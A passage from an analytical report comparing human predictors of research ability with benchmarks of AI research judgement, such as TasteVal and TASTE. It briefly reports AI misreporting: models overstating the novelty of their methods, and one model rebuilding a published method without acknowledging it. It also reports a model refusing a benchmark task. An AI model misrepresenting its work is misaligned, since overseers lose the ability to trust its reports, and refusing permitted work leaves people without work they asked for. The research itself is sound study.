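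Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure creativity. *Relationships of personality to differential conceptions of creativity*, a review of 96 studies, found that personality accounted for up to eight times as much variance with some measures of creativity as with others. The link was stronger when participants rated their own creativity than when other people rated it. People who think well of themselves may describe themselves as both curious and creative, which would produce a correlation between the two ratings even if they were neither.

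### Faking and old samples

Participants in these studies had little reason to lie, but applicants who want a place have good reason to, and are unlikely to tick "gives up easily". Faking does the most damage when a department is very selective. If one applicant in ten inflates their score by a standard deviation, and these applicants would otherwise score like the rest, a department that admits the top tenth will give them about a third of its places.

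Defenders of biographical inventories reply that many of the items are checkable facts. Another answer is to have observers do the rating, as at Berkeley. A 1971 study by Ravenna Helson compared creative female mathematicians with less creative ones of similar IQ. Observers who didn't know which group each woman was in rated the creative women as more rebellious and more unconventional in their thinking.

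Helson's work also partly answers the complaint that this research describes men who trained around the mid-20th century. A study that followed women from age 21 to 52 found much the same role for tolerance and psychological mindedness as Feist and Barron found in men. However, almost half of McCabe and colleagues' students were women, and several preferences that distinguished future leaders among the men, such as a willingness to work at weekends, did not do so among the women.

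A department should not use a personality questionnaire to choose among applicants, because the correlations are weak even when people answer honestly. It can assess persistence more safely by asking every applicant and referee to describe a project that went wrong and what the applicant did over the following months, because two accounts of the same events are harder to fake than questionnaire answers.

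## Checking whether human predictors apply to AI systems

An exam can predict how well people do work it doesn't cover because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Someone who is good at number puzzles is more likely than average to read well, learn quickly and spot a flaw in an argument. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor, which is the single dimension that best summarises people's scores on many tests, usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in those scores.

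Anyone who uses a test score to forecast how well an AI system will do research assumes that its abilities go together as they do in people, but sometimes they don't. A person who passes a graduate chemistry exam can almost certainly get better at a board game by playing it. Language models could pass such exams, but in July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that they struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. That gap soon narrowed. In a later update, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that three newer models improved substantially over ten games.

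### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a standard check for whether a test works the same way in two groups. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the score on question i as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

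Here ξ is the ability, ε is noise, α reflects how easy the question is, and the loading λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability. Full invariance requires α, λ and the distribution of ε to be the same in both groups. If one group has seen a question before, α is higher for that group, and its members score higher than equally able members of the other. If one group answers by reasoning and the other from memory, λ differs as well, and a high score no longer indicates the same ability in both groups.

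Personality questionnaires fail this check. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that the loadings for language models differed substantially from those for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The usual reliability statistic might not reveal this problem, because it could still be high for their answers.

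Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and develop new ones. This seems too strong for tests of ability. If a model solves a hard physics problem that it has never seen, it can solve that kind of problem, whatever the score would mean for a person. Invariance matters when an evaluator infers from the physics score that the model would also be good at choosing experiments. Invariance is not enough to justify that inference, because the same ability could contribute more to research in people than in models.

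### A general factor across models

The best argument for using test scores anyway is that scores on different benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, correlate even more strongly than scores on different human ability tests. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in creativity, with one factor accounting for 81.5 per cent of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains.

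Part of the reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. The invented example below shows how misleading this can be.

| Model | Released | Benchmark score | Research judgement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2025 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.92 with research judgement. But within each year, the model with the higher benchmark score has worse judgement. A forecaster could use the benchmark to predict that next year's models will do better research, but a laboratory that used it to choose between models E and F would pick the one with worse judgement. For a similar reason, forecasts of the h-index look more accurate than they are when they mix scientists at different career stages.

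*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured this effect using the scores of 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor. Removing the time trend lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, so a strong general factor remains among models of the same age. Removing the whole trend may overcorrect, because some of it is real progress.

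Zhu also tried to predict scores on each benchmark from scores on the other 11. With the statistical methods that worked best, three factors predicted slightly better than one, so a single overall score leaves out some useful information. But none of the 12 benchmarks is a complete research project, and the general factor may not extend to complete projects.

### Strong models that fell short in research

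Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this directly for Epoch AI. They asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method in a paper neither model had seen.

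By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after allowing for the method's slower training and excluding improvements that the rules didn't allow. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so their scores could look better by chance, and in their write-ups they overstated how new their methods were.

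In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data in tables differ from the data a model was trained on. Claude had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed Claude's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

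The model did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and its first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But it dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, poorly designed tests. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the model mostly responded by adding caveats.

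Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the model to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix, but it overcame every obstacle except one software bug. Even specialists were therefore poor at predicting which research skills the model had.

These studies don't show that the models were worse than typical researchers. Owen and Bye compared them with a human method that had already succeeded, and many researchers given the same task would presumably have failed too. The researchers whose questions Kirgis and colleagues used had spent months on them, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are a tiny sample, although repeating one with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

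Newer models have since appeared, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports rapid progress (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But the problem remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, met the standard it expects of its employees.

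### Where AI research has succeeded

AI systems have also done research that very few people could do. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain computational problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Her assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail at research because they can't have original ideas.

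In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the experts rejected, developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. Its best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

One explanation is that the successful projects had a reliable way to check the answer. A computer can verify a formal proof, and Chen and colleagues' agents could check whether a benchmark score improved. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the model had to decide for itself what evidence would answer the question. If this explanation is right, benchmark scores should predict how well an AI system does research more accurately in mathematics than in fields where researchers must also define what counts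 as success.

A checkable score can't be the whole explanation, because Owen and Bye's task had one too. The human comparison also differed, and beating what someone can develop in eight hours is easier than matching a published method that may have taken months.

### Material seen in training

A model's training data may include a test's questions and answers. Developers also adjust their models to do well on known benchmarks, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out. Both can raise a model's scores without making it better at research.

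The differences between people and AI systems probably affect knowledge tests more than other predictors. A student's knowledge of chemistry may be a sign of interest and quick learning, but a model's knowledge may mostly reflect the text its developers collected.

Owen and Bye later ran their task with two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

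Evaluators can reduce the problem of memorised answers by using unpublished questions or, as *TasteVal* does, by keeping their tasks private. They can also use open mathematical problems, which have no published answer for the model to memorise. But knowing the literature helps researchers, so a test that excludes everything a model has read would miss a real advantage.

### Persistence and budgets

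A scientist who keeps going after failed experiments will probably do so on the next project, but a model's persistence depends partly on how long its users let it run, what they tell it to do, and how the surrounding software manages its memory. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from one of the ARC tests, in which a model solves problems through a series of actions. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Because these software changes nearly tripled the score, it is doubtful that the first score measured the model's ability.

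Budgets and instructions don't fully determine how persistent a model is. Kirgis and colleagues encouraged Claude Opus 4.8 to use its whole budget, but it used less than half in both projects. In one, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Giving up early may therefore be a stable tendency of the model, like a personality trait in a person. An evaluator could measure this tendency better by recording what the model does with a large budget than by giving it a grit questionnaire.

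### Running many copies

A laboratory can run thousands of copies of one model, whereas it can hire a given scientist only once. Under the equal-odds rule, more attempts by scientists should bring proportionally more hits. Whether the rule holds for copies of one model depends on how similar their attempts are.

Suppose a model solves 2 per cent of the problems in some field on a single attempt. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts at one problem have an 87 per cent chance of solving it. But if the model solves the same 2 per cent of problems every time and never solves the rest, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen problem have the same 2 per cent chance as one. The average success rate per attempt is the same in both cases, but in the second the extra successes repeat discoveries the model has already made.

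Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR think AI research is closer to the second case. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the apples it can reach. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer quotes their estimate that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional work. Running an agent twice would not produce two weeks' worth, because the first run would already have found the improvements within the agent's reach.

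Spreading attempts over different problems should work better than repeating the same ones. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372, about 9 per cent. Another 4,000 problems of similar difficulty might yield about as many results, as equal odds would predict. Repeating the first 4,000 with the same model would probably yield fewer new ones.

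When copies of an agent share partial results, they can also achieve more than a single agent run many times from the same starting point. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve its version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, although a mathematician disputes where the method came from.

Sharing results doesn't necessarily lead to more varied ideas. PreScience, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Chicago, uses about 100,000 real papers to test whether models can predict how research develops. In a simulation of 12 months of AI research, the simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote in that time. The simulation was of ordinary papers, so it doesn't rule out occasional brilliant ideas. But it suggests that a thousand copies of one model would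 explore less than a thousand scientists would, even if the model were as good as the average scientist. The general factor in *AGC-Bench* doesn't settle this, because it concerns which models are more creative, and a highly creative model could still give much the same ideas every time.

### Too few independent models

Checking a predictor in people requires hundreds of independent cases, but many AI models are slight variations on one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. Far fewer models are good enough to attempt research. *TasteVal* tested 20, some of them from the same developers.

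With ten independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. If the observed correlation between a benchmark and research quality were 0.50, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.19 to 0.86. Testing each model at five reasoning settings would give 50 rows of data but would add much less information than testing 40 new models.

Krakauer's results show how unreliable small samples are. The general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. The later group contained just four models, so the drop is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still had a dominant general factor.

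AI evaluators have two advantages over psychologists. They can give a model the same task many times without it remembering earlier attempts, which makes its average score very reliable. They also don't have to wait ten years to see how the model's research turns out.

### Human standard deviations as a unit

Some forecasters place AI research judgement on a human scale. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how quickly AI will automate its own development, treats coding and "research taste" as separate skills. Better taste means learning more from each experiment. In the model, a "superhuman AI researcher" has taste equal to the best human researcher's. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median researcher at a leading AI project.

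Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment, a figure that came up in discussion of the model. The superintelligent researcher would then be nine standard deviations above the median. If every three standard deviations multiply the value by 3.7, it would get about 50 times as much from each experiment (3.7 cubed). The model's upper limits on taste would reduce this figure.

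The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If the best researcher gets 3 times as much value as the median one, the superintelligent researcher gets 27 times as much. If the best gets 4.5 times as much, the superintelligent researcher gets 91 times as much.

The evidence that each standard deviation of taste has the same multiplying effect comes partly from a survey of 12 people. Their answers implied that taste rises about as steeply near the top of the human range as across the whole upper half. One of the model's developers advised treating this result with great caution. Even a perfect survey could describe only the human range. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be nine standard deviations above the median, so nobody has observed what such a researcher could do.

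The size of a standard deviation also depends on the comparison group. An AI system might be three standard deviations above the average of all researchers. Compared with a laboratory's staff who average two standard deviations above all researchers and vary half as much, the same system would be only two standard deviations above average.

A single scale also assumes that an AI system has the same pattern of strengths as a person. A model could be far better than any human at interpreting results but mediocre at choosing problems, so no single position on the scale would describe it. Its value would depend on whether people could make up for the weakness, and the AI Futures Model doesn't really include that kind of teamwork.

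Forecasters still need a way to compare AI systems with people, and the alternatives have faults too. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Redwood Research prefers standard deviations to rank order because it expects ranks to understate gains at and beyond the top of the human range. AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of its inputs are intuitive guesses. Standard deviations are a reasonable rough unit within the human range if the forecaster names the comparison group, but forecasts beyond that range rest almost entirely on the assumption that the human pattern continues.

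## Building and validating measures of AI research skills

Predictors of research ability in humans may not apply to AI systems, but evaluators can try to measure research skills in those systems directly. Several new benchmarks do this for research judgement, which AI researchers often call research taste. Each produces a component measure, which is a score for one part of research in isolation. Such a score is useful to a laboratory or forecaster if it predicts a model's performance on whole projects better than the model's general ability alone does.

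A century of testing people suggests that developers should first decide what counts as success, then isolate the skill, check the answer key, collect enough tasks, and finally compare the scores with results on whole projects. They have made good progress on every step except the last.

### What makes one research choice better than another

TastyBench, a benchmark from December 2025, uses citation speed as its criterion. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by trial and error, all with at least 20 citations, then narrowed them to 38 and ranked these by how fast they had gained citations over 15 months. A model reads pairs of summaries that omit the results and chooses the better project in each pair. Its choices are combined into a ranking, which is compared with the citation ranking. Three leading models of late 2025 did about equally badly. Even after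 reading each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a ranking that had a correlation of only about 0.53 with the citation ranking (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.25 to 0.72, based on 38 papers).

Citation speed is easy to measure and requires no experts, but it also reflects fame and fashion. Excluding papers with fewer than 20 citations also removed most of the failures that a good judge should avoid.

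Baig and colleagues' benchmark, TASTE, scores a model by how often it prefers the same AI safety proposal as an experienced researcher. This works for questions that no experiment can settle soon, such as what risks future AI systems will pose. But when the researcher is wrong, a model scores higher by agreeing.

*TasteVal* uses realised results as its criterion. A model chooses experiments, a coding agent runs them, and the score depends on the quality of the final product. Laboratories care more about results than about citations or opinions, so this is the best of the three criteria where it is available. Using this criterion restricts the benchmark to problems that a computer can score quickly, usually in under ten minutes.

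Other benchmarks use the published record. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and scored the proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. A brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly under this criterion.

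In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked language models and journal editors and board members to read a study's research question and theoretical framing and guess which of four tiers of journal, ranked by prestige, had published it. In management research, 11 leading models averaged 31 per cent correct, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The majority vote of the editors and board members was right 42 per cent of the time. A very small language model reached 59 per cent after about an hour of training on past examples.

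That is impressive as a forecast of where studies appear, although the editors had no comparable set of examples to learn from. A model that small could hardly run a research project, yet it beat the editors because it had learned which topics and framings good journals tend to publish. Once developers train a model directly on a measure of one component of research, a high score may no longer indicate the wider skill.

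### Separating judgement from coding

A model that codes badly will get poor results from good experiments. *TasteVal* therefore splits the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the researcher, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, and is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

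The eight tasks are private, but the developers published an example task that they don't use for testing. In the example, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (fragments of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small language model trained on that selection predicts new text. A researcher might start by giving each language an equal share, then test whether removing cookie notices and spam helps more than repeating the few good pages in Zulu.

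The developers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one specialised AI chip. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

The developers compare a model with that baseline by calculating a compute multiplier, which is how many times as efficiently the model uses computing time. The scores below are invented, with the expert's final score set to 1.

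| Hours of computing used | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The expert needed 40 hours to reach a score of 1.0 and the model needed 20, so the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model scored 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.8 in 10 hours, the weaker model's multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25. The developers take the geometric mean of the multipliers over runs and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

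Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This probably understates its lead over a typical expert, because the baseline is the best of about three people on each task, while the model's figure averages six runs. A run also cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. However, Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, which the developers treated as missing data rather than a failure.

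Splitting the work could have distorted the scores, since a researcher who never sees the code may miss something important. To check this, the developers had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all eight tasks both as a researcher directing the coding agent and as a single agent doing everything. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the work split and 0.80 without. The ratio was 1.05, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still have made a moderate difference in either direction. The check also covered only one model, and another might lose more from the split, for example if it notices problems mainly by reading its own code.

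A model that is good at one part of research judgement may not be good at the others. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TasteVal* supplies the question, so a high score is evidence that a model can design and interpret experiments, but very little evidence that it can choose problems.

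When the developers put their results into the AI Futures Model, its median forecast for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They had to assume that the parts of judgement they did not measure, including the choice of problems, improve as fast relative to general capability as the parts they did measure. If choosing problems improves more slowly, late 2028 is too early.

### Checking the answer key

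A benchmark that uses expert opinion as its answer key needs evidence that other experts would give the same answers, whereas one that uses realised results has a fairly objective key. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten AI safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Random preferences would match 50 per cent of the time.

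| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before any filtering, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than expected by chance. Keeping only the confident judgements made after discussion raised agreement to 68 per cent. It is less clear that discussion itself helped, because agreement across all judgements fell slightly afterwards. Agreement among confident judgements rose from 59 to 68 per cent after discussion, but each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

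Recordings of the discussions help explain the low agreement. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23 per cent, the two disagreed about what experiments would show, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21 per cent, they differed over how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty. More discussion may not resolve the last two kinds, though running the experiments could settle many of the disagreements about results.

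The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the answer key an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues report 83 per cent agreement from a stricter calculation, which uses only the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

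Agreement of 77 per cent also limits what a perfect judge could score. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with the same probability and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers would then agree 77 per cent of the time if each were right about 87 per cent of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would score about 87 per cent, because the answer key would be wrong on the rest. If the researchers share some mistakes, the model would score even lower.

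The filtering also made the test easier than real funding decisions. Funders need help mostly with choosing between proposals that have similar scores, and the benchmark leaves those choices out because the experts couldn't agree on them.

### Collecting enough tasks

Claude Fable 5 scored highest on TASTE, at 60 per cent. With 92 pairs, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/92), so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. Halving its width would take about 370 pairs. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals and one unusual proposal can affect ten answers.

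Fable 5's score is also less impressive because it was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed on the 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60 per cent on average and the worst about 40. The actual scores ranged from 41 to 60 per cent. Each model's score averages two versions of the prompt, which should narrow the range that guessing would produce, so Fable 5 may have some real skill. But the results give little reason to rank the models.

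The evidence for Fable 5 is stronger on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69 per cent. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. On these pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. The overall score therefore partly measures how much the question in the prompt sways a model's judgement.

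Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so it is hard to tell whether strength in other work doesn't carry over to judging proposals or the benchmark is too small and noisy to show that it does.

Critics also object that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models typically wrote no more than a few thousand tokens, including their reasoning. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which supports the objection, but the other models did not improve consistently. The researchers could revise their answers after talking to a colleague, while the models had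 no similar opportunity. The results therefore show only that, when both worked quickly, the models agreed with the answer key less often than researchers who had discussed the proposals.

*TasteVal* has a similar problem because it has only eight tasks. A model's multiplier can differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more, so repeating the same tasks would hardly narrow the confidence interval. Human work samples have the same weakness, and the remedy for both is to add new tasks. With 32 tasks that varied as much as the present ones, the interval around 2.3 would shrink to roughly 1.7 to 3.2. With three experts per task at the present cost per attempt, the 24 extra tasks would cost about $660,000.

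A narrower skill is easier to sample. The same developers also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. However, the experiments came from only four tasks, so they are much less varied than you might expect from so many.

### Efficiency, final quality and new methods

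The choice of score can change the apparent rate of progress. In *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both trends can hold because research on these tasks has diminishing returns. In the invented example above, each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score. The model has a multiplier of 2, but its final score is only 10 per cent higher than the expert's. If a later model scored another 0.1 higher at every stage, it would match the expert after ten hours, for a multiplier of 4. Its final score would be 1.2, only 9 per cent above the first model's 1.1. The improvement would matter more to a laboratory short of computing time than to one that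 wants the best possible result.

Neither score rewards novelty itself. The developers had an AI model classify 540 submissions by 18 models according to how far they departed from published methods. Most tuned a known method or combined several, a few modified a known method, and none contained an invented component. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also contained none.

The human experts didn't invent any methods either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent tuned known methods, 72 per cent combined them and 8 per cent modified them. So the results don't show that models are less inventive than experts. A more likely explanation for the lack of new methods is that 40 hours on one chip favours careful use of existing ones. If so, a laboratory that wants new methods needs a different test.

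The transcripts did show a difference in how carefully people and models treated results. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### Testing the score against whole projects

A measure of one research skill needs follow-up to check whether scores predict performance on whole projects, which tests of scientific reasoning in people mostly lack. The comparison between split and undivided agents doesn't provide this check, because both attempted the same eight tasks. A whole project may also involve finding a problem and deciding what evidence would answer it.

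In one experiment, *TasteVal* hid the scoring rule and the practice scores on four tasks, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts they were compared with had seen the scoring rule, so the lower multipliers don't show how models and people would compare if neither could see it.

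Fable 5.1's multiplier was 1.68, above the expert baseline, though its confidence interval included scores below the baseline. But the model did not match the human result on Owen and Bye's research problem. One project is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a multiplier above 1 as a sign that a model can replace a researcher.

A proper test would have two models direct otherwise identical groups of agents on the same research question. Experts who don't know which model directed which project would then judge the finished papers. If the model with the higher judgement score produces the better paper 65 per cent of the time, an evaluator would need about 85 pairs of projects for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. At the $3,000 of model use that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each project, this would cost about $510,000, before paying for experiments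 and reviewers. A leading AI company could easily afford this, though it would be a lot for a university.

### Comparing models released at the same time

A judgement score that predicts good research may still only repeat what general benchmarks already show. *TasteVal* compared each leading model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two straight lines, joined at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, fitted the data with an R² of 0.95 (a correlation of about 0.97), so the judgement score looks almost redundant.

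But the models were released between 2023 and 2026, so much of this correlation may just reflect general progress over time. Release date alone fitted the multipliers equally well, with an R² of 0.96.

The relationship also changed at the break. A ten-point gain on the index went with a 1.6-fold increase in the multiplier before GPT-5.2 and a 4.5-fold increase after it. A forecaster relying on the earlier line would have badly underestimated the newer models, despite the close fit.

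Pooling models from several years widens the range of both scores, the reverse of range restriction. The same formula roughly estimates the correlation among models released at about the same time, if the scatter around the line stays the same.

| Spread of general capability, compared with all years pooled | Correlation with the judgement score |
|---:|---:|
| The same | 0.97 |
| Half | 0.91 |
| A fifth | 0.66 |
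| A tenth | 0.40 |

The true correlations could be higher, because some of the scatter is measurement error. But a correlation of 0.97 over three years can coexist with a fairly weak correlation among the models a laboratory could choose from today.

How much a judgement score adds to the general index depends on how strongly the two correlate. Suppose each correlates 0.60 with the quality of whole projects. If they correlate 0.97 with each other, using both hardly improves the forecast. If they correlate 0.40, the best combination of the two correlates 0.72 with project quality. The two scores could correlate strongly across models released over several years but less strongly among current models. A judgement benchmark could then add little to forecasts of progress over several years and still help in choosing between two current models.

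There is some evidence that current models with similar general scores differ in practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the Epoch index, but when Hong tested them on Epoch AI's own tasks, graded against Epoch's standard for its employees, Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable. The tasks covered more than research judgement, so the results don't show that a judgement benchmark would have predicted the gap.

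Another way to hold a model's age constant is to change how it works and compare the results. *TasteVal* reports that Claude Opus 5.0 used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently when made to keep thinking between experiments, at 53 per cent greater total cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement. With more tasks, this kind of comparison could show whether better judgement scores lead to better projects from the same model.

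### A checklist for component measures

An evaluator can judge a new measure of an AI research skill by asking:

- What makes an answer right, and could a model learn to give right answers without having the skill?
- Does the score stay about the same when a different agent does the coding?
- How often do qualified people who didn't write the answer key agree with it?
- How wide is the confidence interval once it allows for differences between tasks as well as between runs?
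- Did the people and the models have the same information, and enough time to use it?
- Among models released within a few months of each other, do those with higher scores produce better whole projects?
- Does adding the score to a general capability index improve the forecast for projects that played no part in fitting it?
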